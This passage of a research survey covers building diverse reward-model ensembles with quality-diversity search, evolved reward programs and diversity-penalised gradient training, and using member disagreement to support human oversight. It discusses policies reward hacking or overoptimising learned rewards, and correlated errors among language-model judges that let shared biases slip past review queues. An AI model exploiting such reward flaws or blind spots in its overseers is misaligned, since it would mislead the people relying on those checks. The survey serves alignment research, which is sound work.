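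Evolution can also choose the archive's axes. Bossens and Tarapore (2021), in *On the Use of Feature-Maps and Parameter Control…*, evolved ways of combining many basic features into a few axes, and judged each by how well the resulting archive helped a robot arm recover from damage. Non-linear combinations scored 15 times as high as linear ones on this measure. For reward models, developers could deliberately add a bias as the equivalent of damage, and the axes would score well if the archive still contained a hypothesis that resisted it. But a person still has to define the basic features, and developers can add only biases they have thought of.

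### Lexicase selection compared with MAP-Elites

Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, tested whether a search needs a grid. They split one overall score into many smaller ones and used lexicase selection on those. One test problem was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit each of the board's 64 squares exactly once. It is deceptive because a tour that misses a single square may look nothing like a complete one. The overall score is the number of squares visited before the first mistake. The finest split gives each square its own score.

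With 16 or 64 separate scores, lexicase selection found longer knight's tours than MAP-Elites, which used the knight's final square as its descriptor. Lexicase selection also did better on a deceptive maze when Boldi and colleagues scored the robot's progress separately in each part of the maze. It had a higher QD-score on both problems, although only MAP-Elites is designed to raise that score. Both methods used the same number of evaluations, and the results are averages over ten runs.

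Lexicase selection has no archive of its own, so the researchers copied each generation into a grid and calculated the QD-scores from that grid. Because the grid could keep solutions that the population had since lost, high QD-scores do not show that the final population was diverse. However, they suggest combining the two methods, with lexicase selection choosing the parents and a grid storing their offspring.

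The advantage was less consistent on a maze with no deception, where the aim was to reach as many positions as possible with little energy. Lexicase selection did better than MAP-Elites when its cases (the separate scores) corresponded to places in the maze, but its exploration could suffer when they corresponded to periods of time. It therefore produced variety along an axis when its cases were related to that axis, and the same condition applies to reward hypotheses.

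It is also unclear whether fitting a reward model is a deceptive problem. Gradient descent already finds models that fit the preferences well, so success in a maze where direct optimisation fails is weak evidence about which method would produce the better ensemble.

### Reward functions written as programs

In the closest experiments, researchers evolve reward functions written as short computer programs. A language model writes a program, and the researchers train a policy on it and judge the policy's behaviour. The language model then writes new versions of the more successful programs. Most of this work uses simulated robots.

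| Method | New programs per round | Rounds | Kept for later rounds | Returned at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 16 | 5 | The best program | One reward program |
| REvolve | 16 | 7 | Programs at or above their group's average | One policy |
| EvoNav | 8 | 10, 16 and 3 in three stages | Up to eight programs | One reward program |

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write reward programs and gave it statistics from each training run, such as how each part of the reward had changed. It repeated the whole search five times per task, producing 400 programs, and kept one. Policies trained on the final programs outperformed those trained on rewards written by human experts in 83% of 29 tasks.

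Most of the evolved rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones while leading to better performance, and a few correlated negatively. So very different reward functions can train good policies, which is encouraging for building a varied collection. But two reward functions can give different intermediate rewards and still lead to the same behaviour, so a weak correlation does not show that they would make different errors. Ma and colleagues discarded the alternative reward functions that could have been used to test this.

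In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) argue that keeping only the best program makes the search settle too early. They divided the population into 13 groups, called islands, which evolved separately and occasionally exchanged programs. In each generation, ten people watched pairs of videos of the trained policies and chose the better one. The Elo system, which is used to rank chess players, turned these choices into a quality score.

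When a new group of people compared the final policies, REvolve had a higher Elo rating than a version of Eureka with human feedback on all three tasks. It scored 1575 against 1499 for driving, 1586 against 1557 for a running humanoid and 1594 against 1522 for a robot hand. Under the Elo formula, these gaps mean people would prefer REvolve's policy about 61%, 54% and 60% of the time. The evidence that islands caused the improvement is weak, because Hazra and colleagues ran only two random seeds and created just 16 new programs per generation across 13 islands, and because REvolve also combined pairs of programs, which Eureka did not.

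REvolve keeps its population in a database during the search but returns only the highest-rated policy. The other programs could form an ensemble, though the researchers did not try this.

Judging rewards by the policies they produce, rather than by held-out accuracy, can expose reward hacking in the policy's behaviour before selection. However, it takes a lot of compute. One generation of REvolve on the driving task occupied 16 GPUs for about 50 hours.

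*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation for robots that move through crowds. It first checks, without any training, whether each program ranks recorded journeys in the same order as a few simple rules. It then trains small policies briefly, and trains full policies only in the last three rounds. A final ranking picks one program. With pedestrians who changed their goals unpredictably, the robot reached its destination in 93.22% of trials, compared with 86.71% for Eureka. The figure was already 92.93% after the first two stages, so most of the gain came before full training. Running quick tests before slower ones in a similar way could make policy behaviour a practical descriptor for reward models.

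Selecting a single final program can also hide trade-offs. Compared with CrowdNav++, an earlier method with a reward written by people, EvoNav raised the success rate from 89.35% to 93.22% and lowered the collision rate from 7.88% to 4.47%. But the robot intruded more on the paths people were about to take, with an intrusion score of 7.71, compared with 4.18 for CrowdNav++. A grid with intrusion as one axis could have kept the best reward at each intrusion level and let the people responsible for the robot choose among them.

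### Different language models as sources of variation

The variety in an archive also depends on what produces the new candidates. *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) tested this on Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. Language models wrote and modified the programs, and MAP-Elites sorted them by how much memory they touched and by their length multiplied by their survival time. The study compared one model working alone, four copies of one model, and four different models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with about the same total number of model calls in each set-up. In the groups of four, each model regularly sent its best program to the others.

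| Set-up | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four copies of one model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Four different models filled about 37% more cells than four copies did, and the average quality per filled cell was about 13% higher. But a figure caption in the paper gives the four copies the highest QD-score, so the coverage result is more secure. In tests against human-written programs, each of the four models did better in the mixed group than in a group of its own copies, but only Claude Haiku 4.5's improvement was clearly larger than the variation between runs.

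Different language models might likewise write reward programs with different components, and so fill cells that one model would leave empty. But the experiment measured variety along only two chosen axes and did not involve rewards. Models from different developers can still share errors, as the correlations between language-model judges show.

### From reward programs to reward models

None of these studies built a MAP-Elites archive of learned reward models and then optimised a policy against it. They show that MAP-Elites can maintain variety along chosen axes and that evolution can find reward programs that train good policies. An ensemble needs members whose errors are weakly correlated on the outputs that optimisation reaches, and the studies do not show whether the members of an archive would meet this condition.

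Researchers could test this directly by leaving a known bias, such as overrating lists, off the grid's axes. They could build the grid from length and tone, optimise a policy against its members, and measure how differently the members score lists. They would also need an equally accurate gradient ensemble for comparison, and an outside measure of quality to show whether lists were overrated. If the grid's members overrated lists as uniformly as the gradient ensemble did, the extra variety would have been confined to the features the researchers had chosen.

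## Gradient training that is made to keep diversity

Ordinary gradient training does not reward differences between ensemble members, but developers can add a loss term that does. They can still train with gradients, which can adjust every weight in a network at once. This makes gradient training with a diversity term a stronger alternative to lexicase selection and MAP-Elites than the seed ensemble is.

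### Penalising agreement on unlabelled data

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, start from data that several hypotheses fit equally well. If every training photo of a cow shows grass and every photo of a camel shows sand, a classifier can get them all right by looking at the animal or at the background. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several heads (separate last layers). Each head must fit the labelled photos, but the heads should make unrelated predictions on unlabelled photos, which include cows on sand. The loss is

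Σ prediction loss(fᵢ) + λ₁ · Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ · Σ KL(p(fᵢ) ‖ p(y))

I(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data. It is zero if the predictions are independent. The last term keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix, p(y), so that no head gives the same answer to everything.

Rewarding disagreement directly would not work, because a head that always gives the opposite answer relies on the same feature. If both heads output "cow" half the time, their mutual information is 0.69 whether they always or never agree, and zero when they agree on half the photos.

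In the main test, every waterbird in the labelled photos appeared over water and every landbird over land, while the unlabelled photos mixed birds and backgrounds. Lee and colleagues trained two heads with DivDis and used 16 labels to choose between them. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Using labels to pick the better of those networks raised accuracy only to 36.0%. On photos of celebrities, DivDis reached 55.0% on the worst group, compared with 81.1% for an existing method, when both were tuned for that group. Each DivDis training step took about twice the usual time and memory. All the tests used classifiers, not reward models.

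For reward models, the labelled data would be the recorded preferences, and the unlabelled data could be pairs of answers from a policy that has already been optimised. The penalty would then act on any feature that varies within those pairs, such as the use of lists, and nobody would have to name the feature first, as they would with MAP-Elites.

However, the penalty discourages members from making related predictions even when those predictions are correct. If the order of the answers in each pair is random, zero mutual information means that two members agree on half the pairs. Exactly one of them is right on each of the remaining pairs, so their average accuracy on the unlabelled pairs cannot exceed 75%. Developers would have to keep λ₁ small or apply the penalty only to pairs on which good judges might disagree.

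### Many heads on one reward model

Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) tested reward models in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*. Their method, HyRe, puts many heads on one network and has no diversity penalty. Each head's score is the sum of a learned part and the output of a fixed random network. Training adjusts the learned part so that the score fits the recorded preferences, but nothing makes it cancel the random part on unfamiliar outputs, so the heads can differ there. On a 2-billion-parameter network, 100 heads added only 550,000 parameters.

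HyRe then weights the heads using a few labelled examples of the target task. A head's weight is proportional to e^(−errors), so each extra mistake divides the weight by about 2.7. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, with labels from each type of task.

| Scores used | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 88.4% | 94.0% |
| Plain mean of the heads | 87.1% | 94.0% |
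| Heads weighted with 5 labels | 88.5% | 94.7% |
| Heads weighted with 10 labels | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Best possible weights | 93.1% | 97.2% |

The last row uses the test answers, so it is only an upper limit. The heads evidently differed in useful ways, but averaging them did not help. The gain came from outside information about which heads to trust. This gain was modest in best-of-n selection of summaries, where the plain mean won 61.4% of comparisons and weights based on 16 labels won 63.5%.

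### Adapters pushed apart

Separate adapters allow members to differ in more than their last layer. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a network's weight matrix W frozen and trains a small addition, BA, where A and B are thin matrices. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, trained five adapters together on one language model. Their objective is to maximise

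Σ log σ(r̄(x, y⁺) − r̄(x, y⁻)) + λ · average of ‖A‖∗ / ‖A‖F

Here r̄ is the mean of the five scores, and A now stands for the members' A matrices stacked vertically. The nuclear norm ‖A‖∗ is the sum of the stack's singular values, and the Frobenius norm ‖A‖F is the square root of the sum of their squares. For two adapters, each a single row of length 1, the ratio ‖A‖∗/‖A‖F is 1 if the rows are identical and 1.41 if they are at right angles. The second term therefore favours adapters that respond to different directions in the network's internal activations.

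| Reward model | Single, fully fine-tuned | Five plain adapters | Five diverse adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 330 million parameters | 69.4% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 68.5% | 71.0% | 72.0% |

These accuracies show a small gain on the larger model and none on the smaller one. The diversity term had a clearer effect on disagreement during reinforcement learning. With plain adapters, disagreement rose quickly and then barely distinguished good outputs from overoptimised ones. With diverse adapters, it rose steadily as the policy drifted.

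On a summarisation task with a gold reward, the policy still overoptimised the mean score of the diverse adapters. Subtracting the standard deviation of their scores from the mean removed the problem in runs with four seeds. But Zhai and colleagues compared the resulting policy with one trained on a single reward model, so the improvement may come more from the penalty than from the diversity term. They had also relabelled the summaries with the gold reward, which removed any systematic human bias from the training data.

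The method has two further weaknesses as a way to build an ensemble. The first term applies only to the mean score, so individual members need not fit the preferences well. The second term compares weights rather than scores, and different weights can produce nearly the same scores.

### Repulsive and Bayesian ensembles

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, tried repulsion both between weights and between outputs. In the simplest version, each training step moves member i by an amount proportional to

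∇ log p(wᵢ | data) − Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ)

The first part of the update improves the fit. The kernel k(wᵢ, wⱼ) = e^(−‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²/h) is close to 1 for members with similar weights and close to 0 for distant ones, so subtracting its gradient pushes similar members apart. The other version measures distance between the members' outputs on a batch of data and converts the result into weight changes. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) reports that researchers have also applied repulsion to internal features and input gradients.

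On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, repulsion between outputs made disagreement a better sign of unfamiliar images. The chance that an unfamiliar image caused more disagreement than a familiar one rose from 73.6% to 75.8%, but accuracy fell from 85.6% to 84.9%. Repulsion between weights raised accuracy to 85.9% without improving the detection of unfamiliar images. D'Angelo and Fortuin did not test reward models.

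They show that, as the number of members grows without limit, the ensemble approaches the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the data. The posterior is a good target when the uncertainty is about one true standard. When preferences conflict, the ensemble would lose minority hypotheses, as Bayesian reward extrapolation does.

Laplace-LoRA approximates the posterior after training a single adapter. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) gives its formula for the variance of an output's score:

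J · (F + λI)⁻¹ · Jᵀ

J measures how much the score changes with each adapter weight, F measures how tightly the data constrain the weights, and λ is the strength of the initial assumption that the weights are small. Scores that depend on poorly constrained weights therefore have a high variance. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) subtracts a penalty based on this variance from the reward. According to *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), this reduced overoptimization in best-of-n. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses a last-layer version to choose which comparisons people should judge next.

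The method takes little compute because it needs only one training run. But if annotators consistently favoured long answers, the data would tightly constrain the weights that reward length, so the variance would be low even though the score was wrong.

### Gradient lexicase selection

Ding and Spector (2023), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Gradient Lexicase Selection*, combine gradient descent with evolutionary selection:

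1. Make several copies of a network.
2. Split the training data at random and train each copy on a different part.
3. Choose one copy by lexicase selection, with the training images as the cases.
4. Copy the survivor and repeat.

With four copies, this improved on ordinary training in 17 of 21 combinations of network and image dataset. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet18 network's accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.4%. Choosing the survivor at random gave 95.0% and choosing it by average accuracy gave 94.9%, so most of the gain came from the lexicase filter. The largest gain in any combination was 0.7 percentage points, and each result is an average of only three runs.

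The method returns one network and discards the others after every pass through the data. Ding and Spector measured diversity in one network's internal activations, not between members of an ensemble.

Choosing four parents per generation instead of one would not be enough to fix this. If a population consists of four specialists, each with a 25% chance of selection per draw, the survival formula gives a particular specialist only about a 2% chance of lasting ten generations. Lexicase selection needs a large population to keep specialists, which takes a lot of compute when every candidate is a fully trained network.

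### From random weights to a training recipe

*DALex* replaces the case-by-case filter with a weighted average. For each parent, it draws a random number zₜ for every case t from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The case's weight is

vₜ = e^(zₜ) / Σ e^(zᵤ)

and the candidate with the lowest weighted error becomes the parent. If s is 0, this is ordinary selection on the average. If s is very large, the heaviest case outweighs all the others combined, the next heaviest outweighs all that remain, and the rule behaves like lexicase selection. With s = 20, success rates on seven programming problems did not differ significantly from those of lexicase selection. Used inside gradient lexicase selection for ResNet18, the rule cut the running time from 29 hours to 9 with similar accuracy. Ordinary training took one hour.

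The same weights could go directly into a training loss, an idea that *DALex* mentions as a way to add randomness when training on large batches. To build an ensemble, developers could give member j its own fixed weights and minimise

− Σ vₜⱼ · log σ(rⱼ(x, y⁺) − rⱼ(x, y⁻))

This method needs no population, selection or mutation, but s has to be much smaller than in selection. Weighted training on M preferences is roughly as precise as unweighted training on M · e^(−s²) preferences. With 50,000 preferences, that is equivalent to about 18,000 unweighted preferences when s = 1 and 900 when s = 2. Gao and colleagues found that a reward model needs at least about 2,000 comparisons to be useful, which suggests keeping s below about 1.8 for a dataset of this size.

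Weighting each preference independently also would not produce specialists. With s = 1, a group that supplies 2,500 of the 50,000 preferences (5%) would have between about 4.7% and 5.3% of the weight in nearly every member. The members would differ mainly in how they fitted random label noise. Giving one weight to a whole cluster of related preferences would work better. With 20 equal clusters, a cluster's share would range from about 1% to 10% across most members. But developers would have to find clusters that match real differences, and a bias present in every cluster would remain under any reweighting.

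### Diverse outputs under a given reward

Two methods from 2026 adapt ideas from lexicase selection and MAP-Elites to the reinforcement learning stage. Both diversify the policy's outputs and take the reward as given.

Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, keep the parts of a reward separate, such as one score for each test of a computer program. The policy writes three answers in one go, and the set S of answers receives the reward

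R(S) = average over random weights w of: max over y in S of w · r(x, y)

With two reward components, two answers that score (1, 0) and (0, 1) earn 0.75 together, because each weighting suits one of them, while two copies of an answer that scores (0.6, 0.6) earn 0.6. The table gives results on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts. Reward spread is the average distance between the candidates' component scores.

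| Training method | Best of 30 answers | Reward spread |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 0.728 | 0.054 |
| GRPO with new random weights during training | 0.728 | 0.061 |
| Several answers at once, fixed weights | 0.633 | 0.814 |
| Vector Policy Optimization | 0.832 | 0.587 |

Random weights alone hardly diversified the policy, because a single policy trained on constantly changing weights learns to optimize for their average. The recipe for reward models should therefore train each member on fixed weights. The third row shows that a wide spread does not guarantee good answers.

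Vector Policy Optimization offers little benefit when the reward components agree. On UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, the five objectives of an existing reward model rose and fell almost together, and the method did no better than ordinary training. The same problem would arise with a reward ensemble whose members had come to score responses alike. A diverse ensemble could supply useful components, but the method cannot create such an ensemble.

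Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026), in *ELITEREPLAY*, preserve different ways of writing database queries. Before training, they run MAP-Elites with the original language model and keep one correct query for each approach and structure. During reinforcement learning, they add a small loss that trains the policy to keep reproducing these queries:

0.95 · reinforcement learning loss + 0.05 · replay loss

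In 128 attempts per question, the trained model found an average of 9.1 different correct strategies, compared with 6.2 for the best rival method. Replaying ordinary correct samples instead of the archive gave 7.4. Training on the archive first and then using reinforcement learning without replay gave only 3.0, about the same as reinforcement learning alone. Reward models may behave similarly. If so, starting the members far apart would not be enough, and the diversity term would have to stay in the loss throughout training.

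Moussa and colleagues could check each query by running it, but with a learned reward, both methods could produce varied answers that all exploit the same error, such as unnecessary lists in several styles.

### Costs and sources of variation

The table compares the methods that could supply members for an ensemble.

| Method | Source of variation | Weights that differ between members | Reported cost | Tested on reward models |
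|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed ensemble | Random seeds | All | One full training run per member | Yes |
| DivDis | Penalty on related predictions | Heads | About twice the usual cost per step | No |
| HyRe | Fixed random networks | Heads | Less than 1% extra | Yes |
| Diverse adapters | Random starts and a diversity term | Adapters, 1.25% of a 7-billion-parameter model in total | Extra time for the nuclear norm | Yes |
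| Repulsive ensemble | Repulsion between weights or outputs | All | One network per member | No |
| POPL | Random mutation and lexicase selection | Last layer, about 4,000 weights | Under an hour on one GPU | Yes |

POPL needs little compute because it searches so few weights. A random change to D weights typically has an alignment of about 1/√D with the direction of fastest improvement, or 1.6% for 4,000 weights and 0.001% for 7 billion. Evolving complete reward models would also require far more evaluation. A population of 1,000 evolved for 100 generations on 50,000 preferences would need 10 billion scores from the full network, while one pass of gradient training over the same preferences needs 100,000 scores and their gradients.

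Despite these two obstacles, mutation need not be limited to the last layer. Ding and Spector cite a 2017 genetic algorithm by Such and colleagues that evolved networks with 4 million weights for reinforcement learning tasks. EvoPref evolves weights added to a language model, although its candidates are policies rather than reward models.

Evolution strategies, the basis of EGGROLL-IPO, combine many random changes into a single step:

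θ ← θ + α · (1/(Nσ)) · Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) · εᵢ

Each εᵢ is a random direction, F measures how well the changed model performs, σ sets the size of the changes and α sets the size of the step. The sum moves the model towards the changes that performed well, so the method can in principle tune a whole network without computing its gradient. But each round merges all N variations into one model, so an ensemble would need several runs. Unless each run had a different objective, the ensemble's members would again differ mainly in their seeds.

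### Errors built into a frozen network

In a population of last layers, every member's score is a weighted sum wⱼ · φ of the same frozen features φ. Split the true quality of an output into the part that the best such sum can capture and a remainder u:

q = w* · φ + u

Member j's error is then (wⱼ − w*) · φ − u. The first term can differ between members, but the remainder u is the same for all of them. Even if selection made the first terms independent, the correlation between two members' errors would be the variance of u divided by the total error variance. If u accounts for 40% of the error variance, the correlation is 0.4 and the population can never be equivalent to more than 2.5 independent members, whether lexicase selection, MAP-Elites or random mutation produced it.

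Seed ensembles also inherit their features from shared pretraining, but full fine-tuning can change those features, and separate adapters can change them differently in each member. The heads in DivDis and HyRe share one network, so training can change the features they share but can't change them differently for each head.

HyRe's results suggest how much this can matter. Weighting its heads towards harmlessness raised accuracy on harmlessness preferences from 50.9% to 57.7%, while fine-tuning the reward model for harmlessness reached 73.3%. Fine-tuning used many more labels, so only part of the gap may come from the heads. On four datasets where the inputs differed from those in training, such as satellite images from other regions, weighting did not improve on the plain mean. Lee and colleagues suggest that the heads did not cover the behaviour needed there.

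## What a diverse ensemble gives human overseers

The separate scores of an ensemble's members can help the people overseeing an AI system even when the ensemble's mean score is no better than a single model's, as in HyRe.

### Sending disputed outputs to a person

The simplest use is a review queue. Every member scores every output, and a person checks the outputs on which the members disagree. Suppose a system writes 1,000 outputs and 50 of them are bad. The members disagree about 30 of the bad outputs but all approve the other 20. They also disagree about 120 good outputs, so the reviewer has 150 to check.

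One in five outputs in the queue is bad, compared with one in 20 overall. Checking 150 outputs at random would turn up only seven or eight bad ones, so the reviewer finds four times as many in the same time by checking the queue. But the reviewer never sees the 20 bad outputs that all members approved, which make up 2.4% of the 850 that skip review.

Now suppose the developers make the ensemble more diverse, and the queue doubles. The table shows two possible results.

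| Ensemble | Outputs to review | Bad outputs in the queue | Bad outputs that skip review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 150 | 30 | 20 |
| More diverse, same shared errors | 300 | 30 | 20 |
| More diverse, fewer shared errors | 300 | 40 | 10 |

In the second row, the new members add disagreements only about good outputs. This could happen if they differ in how they score tone, while the 20 bad outputs all exploit a bias towards lists that all members share. The reviewer checks twice as many outputs and finds no more bad ones. In the third row, the 150 extra reviews turn up ten more bad outputs. A random check of 150 approved outputs would have found three or four, so here the diversity is worth the extra reviews.

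The reviewer cannot tell from the length of the queue which case applies, because errors that the members share do not show up in their scores. A longer queue also leaves less time for each output. If the reviewer recognised 90% of the bad outputs in the short queue but only 65% in the long one, they would catch 27 with the original ensemble and 26 with the third.

Kohli's test of nine language-model judges from seven model families shows what such a queue might look like. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. A hundred people had answered each item, and their most common answer counted as correct. The judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right. On the other 681 items, the majority verdict was right 63.1% of the time.

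A person who reviewed every disputed item would have seen about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but would have had to review 68% of the items. Randomly checking the same number of items would have covered about 191 errors. The 29 errors missed by reviewing only disputed items were in unanimous verdicts, 9.1% of which were wrong. If the judges had been independent, only about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

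Some of these errors may be reasonable minority readings, because at least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items. Kohli had drawn the 1,000 items equally from those with low, medium and high human disagreement.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kohli also simulated judges that matched the real judges' error rates on easy, medium and hard items but voted independently. Across three datasets, the real panel was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the simulated one. The effective number of independent judges was 2.2 to 2.5 for the real panel of nine, compared with an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 for panels of ten human annotators.

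The panel barely beat its best member on one dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and lost to it on the other two. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges to 1.9.

Larger studies have found the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The average was 60% for 71 models on one public leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. For 349 models on another, it was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

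Shared mistakes affect anyone who uses one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues had strong models grade others by comparing the others' answers with their own, so a mistake that both made counted as correct. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

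similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would give the same answer. If two models are each right on 90% of four-option questions, their expected agreement is 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1/3, or 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, their similarity is 0.46. The full measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, so it also reflects differences in confidence.

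In a study of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Nine language-model judges also gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

The same study contains evidence for diversity. When a larger model trained on a smaller model's labels, it improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy. A weaker supervisor can therefore help a stronger model if their errors differ.

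A varied collection may also contain a right answer that a majority vote misses. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so a lawyer who saw all the answers would nearly always have seen the right one. Random guessing would do about as well, since 15 guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. The lawyer would still have to recognise the right answer, and models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

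All these studies tested language models that answered questions or judged answers, not evolved reward models. Lexicase selection or MAP-Elites might produce members with less correlated errors, but members that share one frozen network could also be more alike than models from different companies. The tested models are older than the best current ones, and newer judges may share more of their errors if the trend with capability has continued.

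### Choosing which comparisons to label next

One person working full time would take about four years to make 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each. An ensemble could save some of this effort by directing annotators to comparisons on which its members disagree. For evolved reward hypotheses, the best comparison would split the population evenly, because a reliable answer would then rule out half of it. If a quarter of labels are wrong, each answer changes the odds between two opposing hypotheses by a factor of only three, so annotators would have to judge several such pairs.

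Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this idea on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained reward models with 417 million parameters on 4,096 comparisons, selecting each comparison from 16 random candidates as the one that seemed most informative. One method chose the comparison with the greatest variance among the ensemble members' predictions, and another relied on a randomly chosen member. Neither did significantly better than choosing comparisons at random.

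To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth. The correlation between ensemble variance and error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Variance therefore explained at most 13% of the differences in error. Shared pretraining may be why the correlation was weak. They also tested only one task and a fixed pool of comparisons, which may have understated the benefit of choosing which comparisons to use.

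Later results are mixed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt and used an ensemble to choose which two answers to compare. A language model supplied the labels. The table shows how much the resulting data improved a policy and a separate reward model over their starting scores.

| Rule for choosing pairs | Answers to judge per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
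|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst answers after judging all | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below about 0.01 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain comparison was about as good as random choice for the reward model and worse for the policy. The third rule also uses disagreement, but only to estimate how far apart two answers might be in quality. It did at least as well as judging all 30 answers. They attribute this to a large gap in quality giving a clearer training signal than a small one between two good answers.

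Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, found a clearer benefit. Their policy writes 20 answers to each prompt, and each ensemble member votes for its favourite. If pⱼ is the share of votes for answer j, disagreement is

− Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

which is 0 when all members agree and 0.67 when five members split three to two. Prompts with high disagreement go to an outside judge for a label, and the ensemble labels the rest itself. In all three runs of a control experiment, this beat sending the same share of prompts to the judge at random.

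Singhal and colleagues' method, AERO, used 31,500 outside labels to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 45,300 for the strongest rival method, and its policy did slightly better in an independent evaluation. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the two methods tied, but AERO used a third fewer labels. The outside labels came from a reward model that always gave the same answer to the same question, so the experiment does not show how well AERO works with inconsistent human labels.

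In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) matched the results of training on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. Their method combines an estimate of reward uncertainty with a new way of choosing comparisons and a small positive addition to each reward, so the tenfold saving can't be attributed to the uncertainty estimate alone. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) covers 12 simulated control tasks. On two of them, one algorithm did much worse when it chose comparisons by disagreement than when it chose them at random.

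The negative result from 2022 therefore does not hold for every method. AERO keeps updating its policy and ensemble and collects feedback on new answers, while Gleave and Irving drew on a fixed pool. AERO's training also pulls each member towards its own random starting weights, which helps keep the members different. Either difference could explain why the results disagree, but no experiment has tested them separately.

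AERO's savings also carry a risk. If all members overrate long answers, they agree, so AERO is less likely to send the prompt to the outside judge, and the policy learns from the ensemble's wrong label. Developers could reduce this risk by sending a random sample of prompts to people.

### Holding back outputs that any hypothesis rates as very bad

Developers can also give each member of the ensemble a veto. They set a minimum acceptable score, discard any output that some member scores below it, and choose among the rest by mean score. Under this rule, the lowest score overrides the others only when it falls below the minimum, whereas always maximising the lowest score lets it decide every choice.

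A veto can protect small groups that a low percentile would ignore, because a single member is enough to stop an output.

A more diverse ensemble also vetoes more good outputs. If 20 members each wrongly reject 5% of good outputs, together they veto 5% when their mistakes are identical and 64% when their mistakes are independent. The higher rate may be tolerable with best-of-n, because about 11 of 32 good candidates would still pass. When there is only one possible output, a veto means refusing or asking a person. In the review example, automatic vetoes would stop 30 bad outputs and 120 good ones, while the 20 that all members approve would still go out.

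A member that has memorised labelling mistakes would also have a veto, so developers should first test each member on new preferences. The evidence that giving members a veto improves outcomes is weak. In Afrin and Shihab's audit, choosing outputs by their minimum score across members did not reliably beat choosing by the mean. But the audit used maths problems, where a wrong answer does little harm, and a veto would be most valuable where one bad output could do great harm.

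### Showing where groups of people want different things

In the college-admissions example, a collection of hypotheses could show overseers that some reward functions favour mentioning the Pell Grant and others don't, along with the answers each would choose. The overseers could then ask which students were responsible for each pattern.

The share of hypotheses in this display that favour an answer may differ from the share of people who do unless training matches the two, as Halpern and colleagues' method does. Overseers would also have to ask people directly how much the grant information matters to them, because comparisons do not show this.

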